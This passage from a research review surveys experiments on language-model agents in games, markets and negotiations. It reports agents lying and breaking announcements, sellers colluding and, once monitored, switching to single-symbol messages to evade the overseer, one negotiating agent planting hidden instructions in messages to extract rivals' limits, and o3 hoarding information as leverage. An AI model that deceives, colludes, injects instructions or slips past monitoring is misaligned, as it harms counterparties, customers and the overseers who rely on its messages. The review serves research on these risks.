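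The hosts had no way to punish only the deceiver. If they stopped cleaning, they would lose apples too, and they could not exclude anyone from the harvest. The game did not allow fines or expulsion, so it does not show whether deception would still benefit the deceiver in a group that could use them.

### Intent in the model's activations

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then tested whether simple classifiers could detect when a deceptive agent that had promised to cooperate intended to defect. They trained the classifiers on several kinds of evidence and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

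| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Words in the agent's private written reasoning | 0.50 |
| Words in its message | 0.65 |
| Persona, moves and other facts about the game | 0.76 |
| Activations inside the model | 1.00 |

The agent's intention was detectable in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, but not in its written reasoning. Similarly, in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the written reasoning behind 4,724 of 8,815 broken announcements did not mention the announcement.

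But the perfect score is weaker evidence of a hidden plan than it appears. The researchers recorded the activations at the point where the model stated its chosen move, so the classifier may have detected only that the next word would be "Defect". The score does not show that the plan was detectable when the agent wrote its promise, or that the model represented the promise as a lie. The agent had also meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds. The classifier for written reasoning looked only at single words and pairs of words, so a person reading the full text might have noticed more.

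### Deception without instructions

These agents deceived because their prompts told them to. *When Agents Lie* tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick without such instructions. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds. Before each move, every agent privately wrote down its plan and then announced a move to the group. The prompt asked separately what the agent planned to do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The study had no condition without announcements, so it cannot show how they affected play, but it does show how much a model's honesty depends on the game. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in a coordination game but broke 61.9% in a game where one player must make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit.

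In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Groups of GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of their announcements, all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 per round. Groups of Llama broke a similar share, 98.4%, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. In most of these cases, the agent's private plan was already to announce one dish and order the other, so it probably hadn't changed its mind.

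Mixed groups were riskier for Llama. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Llama tended to believe the others' announcements and order the cheap dish, while the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. Llama earned slightly less when it spoke last, presumably because it had more misleading announcements to respond to.

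When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They still did not cooperate by ordering the cheap dish, and their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

### A free channel that agents did not use well

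Even agents with the same goal can make poor use of a message channel. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue. They gave the copies different pieces of information and tasks that each required four pieces. The agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked at no cost, and a sender kept its own copy. An ideal group would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of this, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%, averaged over five runs per model.

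Yadav and colleagues next automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of the ideal, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the software made all the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15%. In its private reasoning, o3 often wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and called one piece a "great bargaining chip". A bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece shared nearly tripled its output.

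This is good evidence that o3 treated a shared task as a negotiation, but the method may not always separate unwillingness from inability. When o3-mini made its own requests, the agents answered 95% of them, but its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the software made the requests. The high answer rate suggests that o3-mini was not uncooperative, and the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

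### Sellers that can chat

In the experiments so far, better coordination mostly benefited the players, but when sellers coordinate, their customers may pay more. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, created a market with five sellers and five buyers, all played by GPT-4.1. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could post one offer, and the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its two offers. The researchers ran ten sessions in which sellers could message each other once per round and ten in which they could not.

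| | With seller messages | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval | $88.06–92.87 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |
| 95% interval | $381–521 | $385–919 |

When the sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. Their private reasoning also scored higher for signs of coordination when a smaller model rated it without seeing the messages. But the prices buyers paid did not clearly differ, and the sellers' average profit was lower with messages. Dividing profit by the margin on each lot suggests they sold roughly 43 lots with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers seem to have agreed on prices that many buyers refused, so both sides missed profitable trades.

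Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and any higher price as a sign of collusion. That benchmark is partly a convention, because with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, each trading one lot, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. Comparing sessions with and without messages is therefore more informative than measuring how far prices are from $90.

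Pressure from an employer had a larger effect than the chat. The average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26 when the prompt included a message from the company's chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor profit margins. Monitoring the sellers' messages lowered the price to $86.24, but not when the sellers also faced the threat.

Other experiments give sellers a channel and observe how they use it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which no prompt told the agents to collude. In one case, an agent repeatedly tried a higher price and the other two followed. In another, the agents agreed from the start to fix prices. These cases show that a cartel can form this way, but not how often. Without a comparison market that had no channel, it is also unclear how much the channel contributed. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM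 Agent Markets* (2026) cites an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language model sellers reached collusive prices without a channel, as the Q-learning sellers described earlier did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests possible remedies in the same market, also without a channel.

*Sticky Collusion* examines whether agents that are already colluding continue when the incentive disappears or a new partner arrives. It builds on an earlier experiment, set outside markets, in which collusion appeared in 94% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents openly agreed to collude, and sometimes one agent privately relaxed a rule. Searching the messages for agreements would miss some of the private cases.

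### Why the law treats words differently

Two sellers that charge the same high price have not necessarily broken the law. Linklaters' *Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, explains that parallel conduct is not unlawful in itself if there is no agreement or "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. Sellers normally watch their rivals, so a petrol station that raises its price after the one across the road may have decided to do so alone. A court could hardly order it to ignore its rival's posted prices.

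If the two owners discuss next week's prices, they are doing something they could easily avoid. A seller that raises its price alone risks losing customers, and the conversation removes much of the doubt about whether its rival will raise its price too, just as the word "stag" removed doubt in the stag hunt. Conversations can also leave records, while a court that sees only two similar prices has to guess how they came about.

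Legal systems differ on how much communication they allow between competitors. The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. According to Hovenkamp's *Algorithmic price fixing*, it does not specify who must agree, so using software is not in itself a defence. Financier Worldwide's *Q&A*, a discussion among competition specialists, says the American test is whether the facts support an inference of an actual agreement, even an unspoken one. In the European Union, merely exchanging data that reduces uncertainty about a rival's future prices can be illegal, without proof of any effect. Indirect exchanges, such as those through a shared pricing provider, can also be illegal under British law, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026).

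Under the European approach, real companies could be liable if their agents shared pricing plans as the agents did in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, even though the messages in that experiment did not clearly raise the prices buyers paid and the sellers earned less.

*The robots are coming* (McCormick and White, 2026) describes reports that AI agents outside the laboratory had proposed "a cartel" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. A proposal is not an agreement, and the reports do not show that any prices changed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argued that using a forum makes such a case simpler in one respect, because different parties have communicated. The firm suggested that the people who control how the agents learn and communicate could be held responsible.

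Agents may not always leave such clear evidence. In the monitored auctions of Agrawal and colleagues, after the overseer caught sellers colluding, they could send only five characters at a time. Some then sent a single "↓", apparently to propose lower asking prices, or "~", apparently to propose keeping them the same. A court would have to decide whether exchanging these symbols was an agreement, and would probably need the agents' earlier messages or private reasoning to determine what the symbols meant.

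## Bargaining contests between language model agents

People who use agents to buy and sell will mostly want them to negotiate prices and contract terms. Researchers have simulated thousands of these negotiations. They give each side a private score for every possible deal, so they can measure how much the two sides gain in total, how much each side gets and, in some contests, how often an agent misstates the facts.

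### The size of the gain and its division

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100. A sale at any price in between creates a total gain of $40, the difference between the two reservation prices, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller split it.

A second term can increase the total gain. Suppose the seller could also repair the brakes, which would cost the seller $5 and be worth $15 to the buyer. A sale that includes the repair creates a total gain of $50.

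| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Sale at $95 | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| Sale at $90 with the repair | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Negotiation researchers call raising the total gain "creating value" and getting a larger share of it "claiming value". Trying to claim too much can prevent a deal. A seller that insists on $30 of the $40 and closes 60% of its sales gains an average of $18 per negotiation. A seller that settles for $20 and closes 95% gains $19. The first seller ranks higher if the average includes only completed sales.

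### Similar totals from different styles

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, with two, three or four colours in play. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, nine offers in all, and the other two accept or refuse at the same time. All three players see everyone's chips and all past offers but cannot send messages, so the game does not test how they talk.

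The 216 human participants played for real money. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every combination of values the other players might have, and assumes they will accept any trade that benefits them. It makes the offer with the highest average gain, then rules out any values that conflict with the responses.

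Suppose such an agent values red chips at $0.90 and wants ten of them. If it offers ten green chips, it would gain $4.00 from the trade, and there is a 69% chance that at least one of the other players values red low enough to accept. If it offers nine, it would gain $4.50, but the chance of acceptance falls to 63%. The average gain rises from $2.77 to $2.82, so nine is the better offer. If both other players refuse it, the agent concludes that red is worth at least $0.45 to each of them.

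Bayesian groups achieved 74–80% of the greatest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54–69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42–45%. With three colours, GPT-4o and people were nearly tied, at 62% and 59%.

GPT-4o and the people reached this result in different ways. GPT-4o tended to give more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and often proposed trades that lowered its own score. The other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. These early trades often left it without the chips it needed for a better trade later. People mostly offered about as many chips as they requested, and other players refused their offers more often. Qian and colleagues connect this even trading with fairness, but a one-for-one swap is fair only if the chips have similar values. Trading one for one is also an easy rule to follow, which may partly explain why people used it.

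The Bayesian agents assumed that their partners would accept every profitable trade, and their partners did. They would lose this advantage with people, who sometimes refuse an offer because it seems greedy. Each group also contained only one type of player. GPT-4o was therefore generous only to other copies of GPT-4o, and the experiment does not show how much that generosity would cost an owner whose agent met a tougher negotiator.

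### Warm and dominant agents

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries for a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to write the best instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents met each other twice in each of three negotiations, over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, dates the competition to February 2025, and the journal PNAS published the study in 2026.

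The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed, the total value they created, the other agent's rating of the experience and the number of messages they needed. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the chair negotiation and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

GPT-4.5 then rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on two qualities. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. An agent can have plenty of both. The researchers estimated

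outcome = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

so b measures how results differ between agents that are equally dominant but not equally warm.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | Fewer |
| Value claimed over a single price, all negotiations | More | More |
| Points over several terms, all negotiations | More | No clear effect |
| Points over several terms, deals only | Fewer | More |

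Warm agents also created more total value in negotiations over several terms, but not when only completed deals were counted. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents did well by avoiding deadlock rather than by getting better terms.

That explanation fits the data, but comparing only completed deals can mislead. Suppose warm and cold agents do equally well with easy partners, but only the warm ones reach deals with stubborn partners, and those deals are on poor terms. The warm agents will then earn less per deal on average, even if they concede no more than cold agents do to the same partner.

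The competition also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. A cleaner test would add one friendly sentence to half of the agents' instructions and change nothing else. Long conversations were associated with deadlock, but the deadlock may have caused the length, since two agents that cannot agree will naturally keep talking.

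MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and pleasing its partners.

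Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

### Hidden preparation and planted instructions

The competition's overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its role, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away in writing before it negotiated. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent with the most points over several terms used this kind of step-by-step reasoning and hid it from the other side. That agent also ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and received the second-highest ratings from its partners.

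GPT-4o-mini reasons at length only when instructed to, so the preparation made this agent reason more than many of its rivals did. Many newer models reason before answering by default, so the same instruction would probably help them less.

Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", planted instructions in its messages that led opposing agents to reveal what they were willing to offer. When a partner later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked a question that pushed the partner to reconsider. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 12%, which lowered its place in the competition.

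The attack exploited the vulnerability to hidden instructions described earlier. Every victim in the competition ran on the same small model, so the results are poor evidence of how often the attack would succeed against newer models.

### Language models and business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares models using cases adapted from negotiation courses at a business school. Two negotiators exchange free text for up to six rounds. Each has a private way of scoring the deal and a private fallback that it gets if the talks fail.

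The researchers began with 232 models that responded reliably and had each one play both sides of a property sale that could not work, because the buyer insisted on complete freedom to change how the site was used and the seller insisted on preserving its current use. In six attempts, 83 models agreed on a sale at least once. The remaining 149 then negotiated a job offer with several terms, and only 20 of them produced a valid deal that benefited both sides in all six attempts. After further screening and the addition of newer models, the main contest had 13 models, which were therefore unusually competent negotiators.

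For a human comparison, 23 pairs of students negotiated the same job offer and achieved 87.4% of the maximum total gain. Each model then played 20 negotiations against a copy of itself, and another 20 with a planning aid that, before each message, had it summarise the offers, guess the other side's priorities and plan its next move.

Zhu and colleagues report that the aid raised the total gain significantly for six models, and that with it, none did significantly worse than the students. But their averages exclude negotiations that ended without a valid, matching agreement, which are counted as zero in the last two columns below.

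| Model | Average per deal | With aid | Deals out of 20 | With aid | Average over all 20 | With aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 19 | 19 | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 19 | 20 | 76% | 90% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 19 | 15 | 81% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 20 | 12 | 75% | 52% |

The aid clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5. With it, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals but fewer of them, and they lost more from the missed deals than they gained from the better terms. Some deals may have failed for clerical reasons, since the researchers rejected a deal if the two sides recorded its terms differently, but an owner would still have had no usable contract.

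The students also negotiated against GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain on average and the students took 39.7%. The difference is statistically significant, but the students were always the sellers, so the roles may have contributed to it. The students then received special coaching for a job negotiation with seven terms. They took 53.8% of the gain in that negotiation, and GPT-5, with the planning aid, took 46.2%. That difference could easily be due to chance.

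Both comparisons exclude the fewer than 10% of negotiations that ended without a deal. They show that a model from 2025 could match trained students at bargaining. The wide differences among Zhu and colleagues' models are evidence against the conclusion of *LLM Rationalis?*, also from 2025, that better models do not bargain better.

### When one agent is stronger

If two owners use agents of different quality, the weaker agent may win its owner a smaller share of the gain, or it may accept a deal that leaves its owner worse off than no deal.

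To measure the first effect, Zhu and colleagues had the 13 models negotiate against each other and estimated a skill score, θ, for each one. Leaving aside adjustments for the role and for who speaks first, model A's expected share against model B is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Two equally skilled models would therefore each get half the gain on average. In haggling over the price of a service, GPT-5 scored 0.46 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 scored −0.55, so GPT-5's expected share of the gain was 73%, which would be about $29 of the $40 in the bicycle sale. In negotiations over contracts with several terms, its expected share against ERNIE-4.5 was 55%.

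The weaker model did not catch up when both models had the planning aid. GPT-5's expected share became 74% in price haggling and 57% in negotiations over several terms. Zhu and colleagues describe the aid as raising the floor of competence, and ERNIE-4.5 did move up from 12th to 7th place in the negotiations over several terms, but GPT-5 improved as well.

Deals worse than the fallback were less common. They made up 5.0% of ERNIE-4.5's agreements and 2.2% of GPT-4.1's, or 7.0% when GPT-4.1 had the planning aid. GPT-5 accepted none. Poor arithmetic probably contributed to these deals. In negotiations over several terms, GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own final deal only 5.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5.

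Simple software could prevent most of these losses by checking each agreement against the owner's limit. It could not prevent the first kind, because a deal that gives the owner only 27% of the gain is still better than no deal and would pass the check. The owner may never learn that another agent would have done better. A later section covers real trades between unequal agents.

In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations that compares five leading models to find which performs best. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or the winner.

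### How often the models lied

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for lies in the transcripts, without telling it which models had written them. It had both sides' private instructions, so it could compare a statement such as "my budget is $80,000" with the true figure. It counted three kinds of false statement:

- invented facts used as leverage, such as a boss's refusal that appears nowhere in the instructions
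- false claims about the speaker's own limits, budget or alternatives
- false claims about the rules of the negotiation

Offers, opinions and arithmetic mistakes did not count as lies. A speaker that misstated its own budget had the true figure in its instructions, as in the bidding contest of Ying and colleagues. Invented facts are weaker evidence of lying than misstated budgets, because a model playing a recruiter may make up a boss just to fill out the role.

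The published rates measure lies per message, and one message can contain several. The next table shows each model's lies per 100 messages without the planning aid and its overall rank among the 13 models.

| Model | All negotiations | Single price | Several terms | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 24.0 | 47.9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 33.2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 23.3 | 11 |
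| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 19.6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 22.7 | 16.1 | 2 |
| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 35.4 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 6.7 | 6 |

Most of these models lied more when price was the only term to negotiate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with nothing to trade has to rely on claims the other side cannot check, such as high costs or a rival quote. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied twice as often when negotiating several terms as when negotiating price alone, so a single lie rate for a model does not show how its lying varies with the number of terms.

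The exact figures are also uncertain. Two people counted lies in 96 transcripts. Their counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.76 with their average. When eight models judged the full set, they agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it barely changed when the researchers left out every judgment of a model by another from the same company.

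### Whether lying paid

The rankings in the table don't suggest that the models that lied most did best. Gemini 3 Pro lied most and came 7th, while Grok 4.1 Fast lied less than half as often and came 2nd. Because models differ in many other ways, Zhu and colleagues also analyzed the 3,270 deals that covered several terms and benefited both sides. They tested whether each side's share of the gain was related to the difference between the two sides' lie rates, controlling for which models were playing.

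One extra lie per message was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points of the gain. That difference in honesty is much larger than the average gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which is 0.29 lies per message. A gap of 0.29 corresponds to less than one percentage point, or about $9 of a $1,000 gain.

Even this small advantage may not come from the lies. An agent that bargains hard may both lie more and refuse more offers, and the refusals alone could win it a larger share. The calculation leaves out failed negotiations, so it misses the deals that lies ruined. It also excludes haggling over a single price, where most of the models lied more and where a false reservation price might matter most.

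In the Risk experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, agents told to deceive won more often. This is better evidence of a causal effect because the experiment changed the instructions directly, though only one player could win that game. A similar experiment with contracts would tell half of the agents not to misstate facts and would also count failed deals.

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate each side's suitability for repeat business. The higher an agent's rating compared with its partner's, the smaller its share of the gain. This matches the MIT result that warm agents earned fewer points in completed deals with several terms. In both contests, agents had no record of each other's past behaviour, so a good reputation could not benefit them later.

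### Knowing too much about the other side

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, buyers and sellers miss good deals because their values are hidden from each other, so one might expect agents to do better when they know each other's values. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, each model negotiated with copies of itself.

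In one of the markets, a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one item. All six name a price at the same moment, and they can't exchange messages or revise their prices. The software pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Starting with the first pair, each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until the software reaches a pair whose bid is below the asking price.

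In one condition, agents knew their own value and how the buyers and the sellers ranked. In another, they also knew everyone's exact values. The table shows what share of the greatest possible total gain the agents achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
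| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The bicycle sale shows how this can happen. A seller that knows only its own limit of $60 might ask for $70, and a buyer that knows only its own limit of $100 might bid $90. They trade at $80. If both know both limits, the seller may ask for $90 because the buyer can afford it, and the buyer may bid $70 because the seller can accept it. Then they don't trade, and they lose the whole $40 gain they could have shared.

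The agents' prices moved this way. With exact values, sellers asked for more above their costs under every model, and buyers bid further below their values under every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the software still paired buyers and sellers who could have produced over 99% of the possible gain, but many pairs named incompatible prices. Exact values did the most damage in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain. In those markets, they reduced the number of trades for nine of the ten models.

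The agents cannot work out which price to name from the values alone. If both name the same price, anywhere from $60 to $100, neither can gain by changing its price alone. They face the same kind of problem as France and Italy outside Munich, and in the auction they could not exchange messages to settle it.

When agents could exchange offers, exact values often helped them agree but made the division more lopsided. In bargaining over a single item with at most four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3% when the agents knew both values and not merely that a deal was possible. To measure balance, Erdogan and colleagues used a score based on the price p, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c:

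score = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An equal split scores 1, and a price of $95 in the bicycle sale scores 0.44. GPT-5.1's average score among completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

How the agents split the gain depends largely on the order of moves. In a two-message negotiation, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. A GPT-5.1 seller that knew the buyer's value took 97.3% of the gain when it made the offer and 0.4% when it had to respond. Several models split the gain more evenly in longer conversations, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they moved first in a six-message negotiation.

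In a third market, two agents traded goods and could talk freely. Exact values helped some models and hurt others. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the possible gain, while GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. GPT-6 Sol had little room to improve, and it used the extra information to make more counter-offers that raised its own gain but lowered the total. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

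Talking could make up for some of the missing information. When Erdogan and colleagues extended the conversations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points if the agents initially knew only their own values, but 2.8 points if they already knew everything. Talking also gave agents a chance to mislead. GPT-5.1 once described a counter-offer as "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they agreed on a more even deal.

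Information can also hurt the agent that receives it. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. Sellers that knew the buyer's priorities got worse results than sellers that did not, and failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. The informed agents identified what the other side wanted with over 70% accuracy, but sellers conceded the buyer's preferred model, colour and interior while the final price moved by less than $1,000.

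Venkit and colleagues blame the models' agreeableness. That could explain why the sellers made concessions for little in return, but agreeable sellers should also close more deals, and these closed fewer. Perhaps some sellers conceded the extras early and then had nothing left to offer when the talks stalled over price.

An agent's owner can therefore have good reason to keep its reservation price private, even from an honest partner. The information can still be useful to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues gave everyone's exact values to a mediator that looked for the largest total gain and proposed a deal that both agents could accept or refuse. The results were close to the best possible. In the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better when they had only a ranking of what the other side wanted than when they had its exact values.

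## Experiments on making agreements hold

In a bargaining contest, the game usually ends when the two sides agree, and the software awards the points. Outside a contest, one side still has to deliver the goods and the other has to pay, and by then either may prefer not to. Game theory explains why unenforced promises can fail, so researchers have tried adding punishments, fines, mediators, readable code and written contracts. A program can check a deal about moves by comparing the agreed move with the actual one, but if the deal is in words, someone first has to decide what the words require.

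### Contracts over moves in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues let agents trained for no-press Diplomacy make contracts without using natural language. A contract restricts the orders that two players may give in the coming turn.

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is a peace treaty, which takes effect if both propose it. Neither player may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. In the Propose-Choose protocol, a player can offer each of the others a contract that specifies all the orders both will give. Each player then picks one contract from those it has offered or received, and two players have a deal if they pick the same one.

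To choose between contracts, an agent simulates the next turn many times and estimates how each contract would change both players' chances of winning. In the Propose-Choose protocol, it prefers the contract with the largest product of the two gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose France and Italy each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise their chances to 17% and 11%, and another would raise both to 13%. The products are 7 × 1 = 7 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the agent prefers the even contract, although the uneven one has the larger total gain. Italy would also be more likely to turn down the uneven contract for a better offer from another player.

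When the software forced players to keep their contracts, agents using Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. With peace treaties, they won up to 56% more often. Both groups used the same underlying networks, so the contracts account for the difference.

### Punishing players who break contracts

Kramár and colleagues then removed the enforcement and added agents that accept contracts but may break them. A "Simple Deviator" chooses its orders as if it had no contract. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for the orders that best exploit this. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

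The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal with a player for the rest of the game once it had broken a contract, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage. "Sanctioning Agents" went further and attacked the offender. They chose orders to maximise

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one set of orders would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the offender with 30%, while another would leave them with 17% and 15%. The agent chooses the second set, giving up 3 points to cost the offender 15. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, they won more often than the Conditional Deviators.

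Finally, the researchers tested a "Learned Deviator", which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They searched for the thresholds of gain and weakness that worked best against six Sanctioning Agents. With these thresholds, the deviator kept 99.8% of its peace treaties and 99.7% of its Propose-Choose contracts, and it won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than the Sanctioning Agents, respectively. In the games where it broke a peace treaty, it did so on turn 82 on average, and those games lasted 101 turns on average. It won 53% of these games, probably in part because it waited until it was ahead.

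The threat of punishment therefore made the agent keep its word almost always, but didn't give it any preference for honesty. A partner that relied on its record would be in danger only at the end of the game. The Learned Deviator could adjust only two numbers, so a more flexible learner might find better opportunities to break agreements.

Punishment harms the punisher too, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might gradually stop punishing. By contrast, the language models in Madmoun and Lahlou's public-goods game punished each other too much. That game had no contracts, so the agents had no shared definition of an offence.

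### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract can also set the penalty in advance. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) defines a contract as reward transfers between agents that depend on their actions. The agents can still choose any action, but the software moves part of their rewards according to the contract.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two agents get 4 points each if both keep a deal and 3 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. They could first sign a contract under which an agent that breaks the deal gives the other 3.5 points. If both break it, the transfers cancel out.

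| | Other keeps the deal | Other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the deal** | 4, 4 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| **Break it** | 1.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

If the fine for breaking the deal is above 3 points, each agent does better by keeping the deal, even if its partner breaks it. A fine of 2 would only turn the game into a stag hunt, where each agent does best by matching the other's choice. Both agents have reason to sign a contract with the larger fine, because they expect 4 points with it and 3 without it, and neither expects to pay the fine.

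Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Self-interested agents will reach the highest possible total reward if all of them can observe the whole situation, one agent proposes a contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. The theorem uses a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that rules out empty threats. It also assumes perfect enforcement, so an agent cannot refuse to pay.

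The proposer can keep the whole improvement. In the example, it could demand almost 1 point for signing, leaving its partner with barely more than the 3 points the partner would get without a contract. The guarantee of the best total fails if several agents can make proposals, though that might seem fairer.

The researchers also trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward. A contract can transfer reward to the cleaner for each piece of waste removed. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' language models played a similar game without such transfers, and a deceiver could benefit from the others' cleaning. Contracts usually produced far higher total rewards than training agents separately or letting them give voluntary gifts, and often matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents.

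In the harder games, agents had trouble learning which contracts to propose while they were still learning how to act under them. They did better when they practised under random contracts before learning to propose and accept them. In every game, the researchers had already decided what the contract would cover, and the agents only had to agree on one number, such as the price per piece of waste.

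### Agents that read each other's programs

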